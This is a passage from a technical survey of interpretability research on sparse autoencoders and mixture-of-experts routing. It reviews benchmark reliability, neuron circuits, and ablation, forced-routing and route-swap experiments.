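Training SAEs for all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B would take about 312 GPU-hours, at 12 GPU-hours each. That is manageable for a model with two billion parameters, but the compute required grows with the width of the model and the size of the dictionary.

### A router inside the autoencoder

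Much of this cost comes from the encoder, which has to compare every activation vector with every dictionary entry before it can keep the best few. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced it by borrowing the mixture-of-experts design. A Switch SAE consists of N small SAEs and a router that sends each vector to one of them. If the router gives the chosen SAE, Eᵢ, a probability of p, the reconstruction is

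x̂ = p · Eᵢ(x − b) + b

An ordinary SAE with M entries for d-dimensional vectors uses about 2Md weights on every vector. A Switch SAE of the same size with N experts uses about 2Md/N, plus dN for the router. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768 and M = 24,576, the ordinary SAE uses 37.7 million weights per vector and a Switch SAE with 16 experts uses 2.4 million.

Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs with about a tenth of the training compute. But they reconstructed less well than ordinary SAEs with the same number of entries, probably because their experts duplicate each other's entries. If a feature such as "this text is in French" appears in vectors that go to five different experts, all five need an entry for it. Mudide and colleagues found that 5–10% of entries in Switch SAEs had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while ordinary SAEs had practically none.

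Switching to eight experts reduced the explained variance slightly for the residual stream and more for feed-forward outputs. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, it fell from 98.9% to 98.7% for the residual stream and from 78% to 73% for the feed-forward output.

Routing reduced the compute needed to produce the features but did not make them easier to interpret. With equal compute, both designs scored similarly on automated interpretability tests. With equal numbers of entries, the language model judging Switch SAE features recognised more of the passages where a feature was active, but it also wrongly accepted more passages where the feature was inactive. Duplication may also affect the experts of a language model, because a concept whose tokens go to several experts may need a neuron in each of them.

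### How clean SAE features are

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE entries with the coordinates of the hidden vectors they describe. For each unit, they estimated how its activations are distributed on inputs from each of k categories, such as topics of news articles. They then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between these distributions and rescaled it:

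D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The score is 0 if a unit behaves identically on all categories and 1 if its activations for different categories never overlap. The average over all units was higher for SAE entries than for the model's hidden coordinates on all five data sets. On encyclopedia text in 14 categories, the hidden coordinates of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.41, an SAE with about 16,000 entries scored 0.62, and one with about 65,000 scored 0.68. The smallest gain was on texts sorted by emotion, from 0.32 to 0.45 with the larger SAE.

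One scoring rule probably inflates the gain. Fereidouni and colleagues gave a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all came from a single category. Suppose a dictionary entry fires at the same strength on half of the sports articles and never on business articles. The formula gives it 0.56, but the rule gives it 1 if zeros don't count as activations. An entry that fires only once in the data set also gets 1, and larger dictionaries tend to have more entries that fire rarely.

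They also tried to make the model lose one category while keeping the others. When they reduced activations in proportion to how typical those activations were of the target category, the intervention was more selective on SAE entries than on hidden coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole units to zero, it was more selective on SAE entries in only 19 of 40. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how strongly an entry fires, not only on whether it fires.

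Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no consistent benefit from using SAEs to detect concepts, although cleaner units should also help with this. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes either on SAE entries or directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of data, they picked the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than when no SAE probes were available. SAE probes also did not help on average when training data were scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations when labels were noisy or the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

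The entries could still be meaningful despite this result. An SAE's code is calculated from the activation vector, so it can't contain information that the vector lacks, and an ordinary probe can already combine all the vector's coordinates. The code could have helped only by making the right combination easier to find. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", the eight most useful entries included one labelled as mentions of living rooms and one labelled as materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the entry judged most relevant made the probe generalise slightly better to other languages. The labels therefore helped explain what the probe had learned, even though it was no more accurate than the alternatives.

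### What high scores for SAEs can miss

To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which keeps exactly the top k entries for each vector, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the top-k design recovered 99.9% and the others almost none, so the result depends heavily on the design.

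The true features in real activations are unknown, so the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random initial values. These versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

These versions were less random than they sound. One kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but trained the encoder freely. Each direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this version could still learn a great deal. The comparison still shows that an SAE can score nearly as well as a fully trained one when its directions are severely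 constrained, so a high score is weak evidence that the directions are right.

Some benchmarks are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a widely used set of SAE tests and found that scores on two of them, both based on removing a concept, could fall as an SAE received more training. Automated interpretability was fairly stable. Repeating the test on one SAE with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be meaningful. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real but small. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the designs from training noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

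Readable features needn't be useful for controlling a model either. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models. They used an automated measure of each SAE's interpretability and tested how well its features steered the model's writing towards a concept while keeping the text fluent and on task. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.30, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. The correlation vanished among features selected for their strong effect on the next token.

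These findings are also relevant to models with built-in sparsity, because researchers judge them with similar scores. The Sparse Transformer's neurons scored 0.866 on a similar description test, about the same as the partly random SAEs, although the scores aren't directly comparable because the tests used different models and texts. Neither score shows that the units tested are the ones that best explain the computation.

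### Many dictionaries for one model

An SAE's features also depend on its random starting point. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features, compared with 42% for a smaller model, Pythia 160M.

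Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE had a quite different meaning. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Older SAE designs, which use a ReLU and a penalty on total activation, produced shared features more often.

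A small example shows how two descriptions can both be correct. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and it is also about 1.41 times the third. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for avoiding this. The spark of a dictionary D is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. If codes use at most m entries, each vector has only one code when

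spark(D) > 2m

The example has a spark of 3, so codes with one nonzero entry are unique but codes with two are not. A top-k SAE can meet a condition of this kind if it reconstructs every vector perfectly, but trained SAEs have some reconstruction error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that even when two trained dictionaries look fairly similar, they may give the same input different codes.

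Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, and that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses. A model's experts and neurons would also differ if developers retrained it from another seed. But a finished model has only one set of them, so someone studying it doesn't have to choose between sets, as they would with SAE dictionaries.

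### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

The case for SAEs rests on the belief that ordinary neurons are too mixed to study individually. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B, where a circuit is a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. In the main task, the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

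They ranked units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation. If m is the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms, a circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with the full model − m with no units)

If the preference for the correct verb is 4 in the full model, 3.8 in the circuit alone, and 0 in a model with every unit fixed, the faithfulness is 0.95. Another test removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the preference then disappeared.

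A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, and circuits of the same size built from SAE features did no better. The neuron circuit also needed no SAE training and left no reconstruction error.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because many studies used the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's final output rather than its neurons. In a layer FFN(x) = V · σ(Kᵀx), the neurons are the entries of σ(Kᵀx), before multiplication by V. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer units with neurons than with output coordinates. They attribute this to σ acting on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Multiplying by V mixes the neurons, and nothing comparable favours the output's coordinates. A more accurate way of ranking units closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

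Llama 3.1 8B uses SiLU, so nearly all of its neurons are active on every token. Its circuits are small because few of those neurons matter for choosing between "has" and "have". A short explanation of one behaviour therefore doesn't require sparse activation. Arora and colleagues suggest that routing could make neurons even sparser, but they didn't test an MoE model.

Small circuits can still be hard to read. In one study, researchers found 257 important neurons for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 with informative descriptions and put them in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

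### Giving each expert its own output

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between routing and SAEs. It starts from a problem with standard experts, which each add a full-width vector to the layer's output. If one selected expert outputs (1, 2, 0, 1) and another (3, −1, 1, 0), the sum is (4, 1, 1, 1), and nobody can tell from the sum which expert contributed what.

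In MoWE, every expert reads the whole input but writes only to its own coordinates of the output. In the final models, the layer has 768 experts and 768 output coordinates, one per expert. The router selects 38 experts per token, so at most 38 coordinates are non-zero. MoE-X and Monet change the hidden neurons or how experts share them, while MoWE changes only where experts write.

Mankash and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with known causes. Each example has one of 32 hidden causes, which makes certain bits likely to be on in a 256-bit input and in a separate 128-bit target. The model receives the input and predicts the target, so it has to infer the cause. The MoE and MoWE models each have 32 experts and select four at a time. Each MoWE expert writes to four of the 128 output coordinates.

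Dense, standard MoE and MoWE models predicted the target equally well, with 97.8% of bits correct. The two routers carried similar amounts of information about the cause, 2.97 nats for standard MoE and 3.01 for MoWE. Identifying one of 32 equally likely causes takes ln 32 ≈ 3.47 nats, so the selected experts contain most of the information needed to identify the cause in either model.

For each output coordinate, Mankash and colleagues measured its association with all 32 causes and calculated the strongest cause's share of the total. This share is 0.25 if four causes contribute equally and close to 1 if one dominates. MoWE had higher shares than the other models, both for single coordinates and for groups of four. Removing one group also harmed predictions for a narrower range of causes in MoWE than in the standard MoE.

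However, the groups of four are a natural unit only in MoWE, and are arbitrary slices of the output in the other models. A standard expert can represent a cause in its own direction without aligning that direction with any coordinate, and the measure doesn't detect this. The overlap between standard experts' outputs was in fact low, about a tenth of the maximum the formula allows.

### Scores on language models

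Mankash and colleagues then trained 19-layer language models on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and program code. For each of 1,900 coordinates per model, a language model read 20 passages with strong activations, wrote a description, and rated how well it fit 20 further passages. The average rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is r. Because vague descriptions fit almost anything, the judge also rated the same passages against a description of a different coordinate, which gives q. The specificity is

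specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q)

For the standard MoE, r was 0.630 and q was 0.495, so the specificity is (0.630 − 0.495)/(1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.27. SAEs with 12,288 entries, 38 active at a time, were also trained on the outputs of the dense and MoWE feed-forward layers.

| Units | Own description (r) | Borrowed description (q) | Specificity | Model's evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, output coordinates | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
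| Standard MoE, output coordinates | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 2.22 |
| MoWE, output coordinates | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 2.417 |
| SAE on the dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 | – |
| SAE on MoWE | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 | – |

MoWE's own coordinates did about as well as the SAE on the dense model. The difference was 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.070. Training an SAE on MoWE raised its score only slightly.

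The dense model's SAE could probably have been better. Of its entries, 52% never became active, and it trained on about 12 million token vectors, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million for each of theirs. Even so, it had about 5,800 live entries per layer, compared with MoWE's 768 coordinates. Two sets of units with similar specificity can differ greatly in how much detail they provide.

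MoWE also lost most of the predictive benefit of routing. The standard MoE's loss was 0.232 lower than the dense model's, and MoWE's was only 0.035 lower. MoWE's perplexity was about 22% higher than the standard MoE's. The standard MoE had a third more parameters and used 3% more computation, which may explain part of this gap.

The specificity scores come from one trained model of each kind, so they don't show how much the results vary between training runs. The largest model has 364 million parameters. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote and judged all the descriptions. Giving experts separate coordinates also makes the output sparse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Testing a dense layer that keeps only its 38 largest output coordinates would show how much of the improvement comes from sparsity alone.

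### Why standard experts score worst here

The standard MoE's specificity of 0.268 can be consistent with Herbst and colleagues' finding that MoE models have cleaner neurons than dense ones, because the two studies measured different parts of the layer. Herbst and colleagues probed the hidden neurons inside each expert, before the expert's output matrix mixes them. Mankash and colleagues scored the coordinates of the layer's output, after that mixing and after the selected experts' outputs are added together. An expert can have one neuron for closing brackets and another for place names, and both can affect all 768 output coordinates.

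Arora and colleagues' distinction between neurons and output coordinates leads to the same expectation, and a control in the MoWE study supports it. Mankash and colleagues randomly rotated the output vectors, replacing the original coordinates with arbitrary directions. The dense model scored 0.375 both before and after. The standard MoE scored 0.268 before and 0.289 after, a difference within the margin of error. In both models, the output coordinates were no easier to describe than random directions. Only MoWE's score fell substantially, from 0.523 to 0.384.

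The standard MoE's score is therefore weak evidence about its neurons. It may be lower than the dense model's because of which texts produce large outputs. More than half of the passages that most strongly activated the MoE's coordinates were program code, so a description such as "programming syntax" fit many coordinates about equally well. Scoring the hidden neurons of all three models with the same judge would allow a direct comparison with the probing results.

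### Using the coordinates on a prediction

To test whether readable coordinates help explain a prediction, Mankash and colleagues gave the MoWE model the prompt "A right angle is 90". The model predicted "degrees" with 71.5% probability. At the last token, 722 coordinates were active across the 19 layers. The researchers chose four that formed a path through successive layers, with labels such as "numeric literals" and "measurements and distances". Setting all four to zero lowered the score for "degrees" by 1.79, while doing the same to comparable random groups lowered it by less than 0.15 in 95% of cases.

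But the probability of "degrees" fell only to 67.0%. If its score had dropped by 1.79 and all other scores had stayed the same, the probability would have fallen to about 30%. Removing the coordinates must therefore have lowered the scores of competing words too. The score of "degrees" fell only about 0.2 more than theirs, so the four coordinates explain little of why the model scored it higher.

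A second intervention had a clearer effect. The researchers took the seven largest positive coordinate values from the right-angle prompt, multiplied them by 1.5, and added them while the model processed "A rectangle has four". The probability of "sides", originally the most likely next word, fell from 22.6% to 0.7%, while "degrees" rose from 166th place to first, with 9.8%. None of 500 random sets with the same values in the same layers did this. But the researchers chose the prompts and the strength after seeing results, so the example shows that such a transfer is possible but doesn't measure how often it works.

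They also used 15 coordinates to build a detector for requests about making explosives, and added stored values to seven coordinates whenever it fired. The detector fired on 99 of 100 such requests, and each time the model's next word after "I am" became "not", which the researchers counted as the start of a refusal. It also fired on eight of 100 harmless requests, and the stored values produced a refusal word in all eight. Most of the seven coordinates had labels about auxiliary verbs, negation and similar function words. The values therefore seem to promote "not" after "I am" whatever the request, and the researchers didn't test what the model would write next.

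## Interventions: does routing explain what the model does?

Adding stored values to seven coordinates made a model prefer "degrees" to "sides", which is stronger evidence of what those coordinates do than a label alone. Researchers have run similar experiments on routes by removing experts, forcing the router to select them, or copying router scores from one input to another.

### What an explanation has to get right

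Suppose a model completes "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" with "brain", and someone explains this by saying that the router selected a medical expert. If that explanation is right, removing the expert should make "brain" less likely. Removing almost any working part of a network does some damage, so an investigator should also check that the removal harms predictions of medical words more than unrelated ones, and that removing a different, equally active expert has less effect on "brain". The investigator should also be able to predict from the label "medical" alone how removing the expert will affect untested sentences.

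| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Calculate each expert's share of a word's score, without changing the model | The expert pushed towards the word |
| Ablation | Remove one or more experts | The output depended on them |
| Forced routing | Make the router select chosen experts | Those experts can push the output in some direction |
| Route swap | Run one input with the router scores from another | Something in the other input's route affects the output |

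Herbst and colleagues used attribution in their trigger-and-target test, so they removed nothing from the model. Ye and colleagues found groups of tokens that share paths, but this evidence is correlational.

Researchers can ablate an expert by setting its output to zero or by blocking the router from selecting it. Suppose a router selects experts A and B with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and C ranks third. If a researcher zeroes A's output, the layer adds only 0.3 times B's output, so the test measures what A contributed. If the researcher instead blocks A, C takes its place and the layer adds a mixture of B and C with weights that again sum to 1, so the test measures whether C can substitute for A.

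### Removing experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, removed single experts from language models with about 80 million parameters. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert is in effect one neuron. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and sends each token to the experts closest to it in direction.

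Zeroing one expert in a late layer cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Removing this expert also produced the largest overall change in next-word probabilities, a KL divergence of 0.468, where zero means no change. Across prompts, removing the expert with the most weight gave an average divergence of 0.232 in the first layer and 0.162 in the same late layer, the two most sensitive layers.

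The fall in the probability of "brain" accounts for little of the 0.468 divergence. If the lost probability had been spread over the other words in proportion to their original probabilities, the divergence would have been about 0.1. Most of the change was therefore among other words, and the paper doesn't say whether they were medical. It also doesn't compare removing this expert with removing another active one.

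In a separate test that did include a control, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked the router from selecting one labelled expert and measured the probability of the words in its category. Blocking an expert for time words cut their probability by 34%, and blocking one for place words cut theirs by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect. Blocking a random expert, as the control, changed nothing in any of the four categories.

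But that control is weak. A token uses about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts, so a random expert was almost certainly idle, and blocking an idle expert can't change the output. This also explains the near-zero results for numbers and connectives, where the router rarely selected the labelled expert on the test prompts. A fairer comparison would have been to block another expert that the router had selected.

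The researchers also rewrote a place expert's output vector, which cut the probability of place words by 46% on prompts about places and had no effect on control prompts. In another test, they moved tokens towards the time expert in the router's space. This made time words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts, including unrelated ones, with a median rise of 321%.

For six further categories, they picked an expert from its label and steered tokens towards it. Words in the category became more likely every time, by amounts ranging from 3% for social words to 71% for emotional ones. This comes close to predicting new cases, but the result is partly to be expected, because a label lists the words that an expert's output vector promotes most, and giving the expert more weight should promote those words. The test confirms that the label describes what the expert does when it runs, but not that the model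 relies on the expert when it writes about emotions. Only about 15% of the experts had labels that fell into a single clear category.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, applied stricter rules to Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and selects 8 of 128 experts per layer. For each of six kinds of text, they chose a family of 16 experts based on how strongly the router favoured them there. They fixed all the families before blocking any experts. A family counted as a module if blocking it raised the loss on its own kind of text by more than blocking 16 random experts did, and if the worst damage to related kinds of text was at most a third as large.

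| Family | Rise in loss on its own text | Threshold from random experts | Worst rise on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics pass on these averages, though Spanish passes by only 0.002. When the researchers allowed for sampling error, only Arabic passed. Its rise of 1.80 means perplexity on Arabic text went up about sixfold.

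The results also depended on the measure. Blocking the mathematics family looked selective when the researchers measured how well the model predicted written solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, its accuracy fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on general questions. The samples were small (25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions), but the result makes sense if the model uses shared reasoning to solve both kinds of problem.

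The way the families were defined may have made modules harder to find. Salomone and colleagues appear to have defined each family as 16 expert numbers and blocked the same numbers in every layer. Experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer, so each family probably mixed specialists with unrelated experts. Choosing a separate set of experts in each layer might reveal more modules.

### Forcing tokens onto a path

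Ablation shows whether a model needs an expert. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) mostly tested instead whether sending a token through the experts for a concept is enough to produce that concept. They worked mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in which Ye and colleagues had mapped the paths of colon tokens.

To build a path, they ran example tokens through the model and recorded which expert the router ranked first most often in each layer. They then added 8 to the router's score for that expert in a band of middle layers, and let the router pick the other seven experts as usual.

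They first forced colons from Python code onto the path for clock times. The model normally followed these colons with a type such as "int", but with forcing it wrote strings of digits. Digits made up 79% of the characters, compared with 9% without forcing and 2% on a path of random experts. The paper's headline figure of a 44-fold increase uses the random path as its baseline. Compared with the model without forcing, the increase is about ninefold.

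Forcing a path associated with a concept had a weaker effect. The researchers built a path from Chinese words about religion and forced 60 neutral English prompts onto it, so that any effect on English words couldn't come from repeating the example tokens. English religious words were about seven times as likely as on a random path, but their probability rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%. A second list of words that the researchers had kept aside was about twelve times as likely. For money, the researchers also checked the generated text. The path raised the probability of money words, but the model didn't write more of them.

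The effect was specific for only some concepts. The religion path increased the likelihood of religious words more than any other words, and the money path did the same for money words. But the nature path made religious words more likely and nature words less likely. For six of the nine concepts, the path had no reliable effect on the concept's own words, and neither the rarity nor the distinctiveness of those words explained which paths had an effect.

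Besides selecting an expert, forcing also takes nearly all the weight away from the other seven. Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its odds by e⁸, or about 3,000, so an expert that would have received 1% of the weight receives about 97%. Athmaram and colleagues found that the forced expert received about 96% of the weight, while a naturally top-ranked expert receives about 42%.

They therefore repeated the religion test with smaller weights. With the weight set to 0.42, which the model then rescaled to 0.55, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the ordinary model, although the result for the second word list could be chance. With the weight set to 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, which the model rescaled to 0.27, the effect disappeared. At full strength, the religion path also had a larger effect than paths of random experts that the router used equally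 often or that had outputs of similar size. The choice of expert therefore matters, but the expert needs a large weight to have much effect.

These experiments don't show that the model uses the same path when it writes about religion on its own. To test that, the researchers took 64 prompts per concept on which the router had selected a target expert without intervention. They removed that expert at one layer and compared the effect with removing a matched expert from outside the path. For religion, removing the target lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the matched expert. The 95% interval ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less, so the difference was indistinguishable from zero, as it was for clock times.

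One possible reason is that removing one expert at one layer leaves the rest of the path in place, and other experts may make up for the loss. The clock-time prompts also made an effect hard to detect, because the model already gave the right kind of answer a probability of 99.98%. Removing an expert that added 2 to that answer's log-odds would lower the probability only to about 99.85%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the path matters. Removing the whole path during natural use would be a better test, which Athmaram and colleagues leave for future work.

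Other researchers have changed whether models refuse requests by altering selected experts, which also shows that experts can influence behaviour.

### Swapping routes between inputs

Forcing a path gives experts unusual weights. Copying the router scores from another input partly avoids this, because the model produced those scores itself. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) used this method to test whether routing carries a model's judgement about a mathematical argument.

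Nine MoE models received 290 pairs of partial solutions. In each pair, one solution was correct and the other had its first mistake in the last step shown. The models had to judge the last step of each solution "correct" or "incorrect". The margin M measures a model's preference between the two answers and is positive when the model favours "incorrect".

The router's scores contained information about whether a step was correct. In the eight models probed, a linear probe on the scores at one layer separated correct from erroneous steps with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random erroneous step above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the words of the step reached 0.74. A probe on the weights the router assigned to the selected experts, which are closer to what a map of active experts records, reached only 0.69 to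 0.79.

Du and colleagues then replaced the router scores in every MoE layer, for every token in the step, with scores from the other solution in the pair. In all nine models, judgements moved towards the label of the solution that supplied the scores. The swap reversed 6% to 23% of verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 11% for random changes of the same size. In OLMoE, the swap's advantage over random changes was barely distinguishable from zero.

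This result does not show that the route carried the information that the step was wrong, because a swap that merely disrupts the model's computation would have the same effect. Suppose M is −1 for the correct solution and +1 for the erroneous one, and any swap pushes M to 0. The swap then moves the correct solution towards "incorrect" and the erroneous one towards "correct", each by 1, without transferring any information about correctness.

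To rule this out, Du and colleagues kept the input fixed and ran it twice, once with the router scores from an erroneous step and once with those from a correct step. Both steps came from another problem. They then calculated

D = M(with scores from the erroneous step) − M(with scores from the correct step)

In the example, both runs give 0, so D is 0. If routing carries correctness, D should be positive.

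When the researchers swapped scores at a single layer, D was indistinguishable from zero in all nine models. When they swapped scores in every layer, D was clearly positive only in GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.07. They did not correct for testing nine models, and nine independent tests would produce at least one such positive result about 20% of the time even if no effect existed. In six models, they could rule out a D larger than 15% of the average shift caused by swapping routes within a pair. Gemma's result was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

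The test can detect information about correctness when the swapped component carries it. When the researchers swapped the residual stream at one layer, D was positive for both correct and erroneous inputs in eight of the nine models. When they swapped the combined output of the selected experts, D was positive for both in five models. A larger effect is expected from swapping the residual stream, because this replaces far more of the computation than swapping router scores does. Still, the result shows that information about correctness can survive a transfer between problems.

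The likely explanation is that the router calculates its scores from the residual stream. A probe on those scores can therefore pick up information that reaches the answer through the residual stream rather than through the routing.

### Perfect labels on experts that do little

Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, prove that a model's routes can match human labels perfectly without explaining how the model gets its answers. For example, a model might perform one of four operations on a number. The router always selects the expert with the right label, but every expert outputs zero, and a part of the network outside the experts calculates the correct answer. Forcing the router to select another expert therefore doesn't change the answer.

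They also trained small transformers on four operations on the numbers from 0 to 30, such as doubling modulo 31. Each of the four layers selected one of four experts. For some models, training also rewarded the router for selecting the expert assigned to the requested operation, and the router came to do so in every case. The researchers then forced all four layers to use a chosen expert and measured how often the model performed the operation assigned to that expert. They call this rate forced-action fidelity.

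| Models with perfect route labels | Forced-action fidelity |
|---|---|
| Trained on 64 example sequences | 0.37 |
| Full training | 0.95 |
| Full training, plus practice with forced experts | 1.00 |
| The same practised models, forcing one layer at a time | 0.33 |

A model whose answers didn't depend on the forced expert would score about 0.27, because the forced operation is sometimes the requested one and different operations occasionally give the same result. So in the models trained on 64 sequences, the labels barely predicted what the experts would do. But comparable models without route labels had close to chance accuracy on the final answer after so little training, so the low score may partly mean that these models hadn't learned the operations at all.

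Once the models were fully trained, including practice with forced experts, choosing the doubling expert in all four layers always made the model double the number. Forcing the expert in only one layer at a time had almost no effect in the last three layers, where fidelity stayed at 0.27, and a partial effect in the first, where it ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. The label "doubling" is therefore accurate for the four experts acting together, but wrong for at least three of them individually.

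Wang, Gong and colleagues also trained models without some of the transitions (specific steps from one number to another). Forced experts performed their operations perfectly on the transitions in the training data but succeeded on only 0.2% of the missing ones. An explanation such as "this group of experts doubles numbers" would pass every test on familiar transitions but fail on new ones.

### Routing between layers

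The same problem arises when the routing is between layers instead of experts. In a newer design called Block Attention Residuals, each attention or feed-forward part uses its own weighted mixture of the original token vector, summaries of earlier blocks of layers, and the current state, instead of the equal-weight sum in an ordinary residual stream. The mixture weights are visible as the network runs. They aren't sparse like an MoE router's selection of experts, but readers may be tempted to interpret them in the same way.

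*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with this design to an ordinary model of the same size. Javadov loaded the ordinary model into the same software with fixed routing weights, which gave about 84% to the current state for every input. An investigator could therefore plot routing weights for both models, but only the first model's weights could vary with the text.

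The models had to look up the value paired with a key in a short list. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Removing the original token vector lowered it by 7.25 in the trained model and by almost nothing in the fixed one. In the fixed model, only removing the current state had a large effect, lowering it by 8.24.

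As that last figure shows, a large effect isn't enough to establish that routing explains a model's answer. The current state clearly matters to the fixed model, but that model's routing weights are the same for every input, so they can't explain why it gave one answer and not another.

Even in the trained model, a source's weight was a poor guide to the effect of removing it. In the feed-forward parts, the current state received 60% of the weight and removing it caused a drop of 1.25, while the original token vector received 23% and removing it caused a drop of 6.38. The most recent completed block received nearly 10%, and removing it had no detectable effect. The study covers one trained model and one simple task, on which the model was right only 54% of the time, so other models may use these sources differently.

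### How the route and the cause come apart

Redundancy is one reason a readable route can fail to explain an output. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed the most heavily weighted active experts from one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 (under 9% in perplexity). In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.43 (about 54% in perplexity). An expert in a middle layer can therefore have an accurate label and a large weight even though removing it barely changes the average loss. Because these are averages, a particular expert may still have been essential for some tokens.

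Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing statistics predict which expert matters. At 200 positions in a text, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as how often the router uses them, then removed the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked in turn. They did this for four statistics, in five layers of each of three models. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not reliably do more harm in any of the 60 combinations. The router's weight for the specific token did better, but only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was small.

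Removing an expert also changes the input to every later router, which makes the result harder to interpret. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each router score into the parts that come from the token itself, from attention and from earlier experts. The split is possible because the score is a dot product with the sum of those parts, but it requires treating the layer's normalisation factor as fixed. Suppose a later expert's score of 1.6 consists of 0.5 from the token, 0.2 from attention and 0.9 from one earlier expert. Removing the earlier expert lowers the score to 0.7, and the router may then select a different expert.

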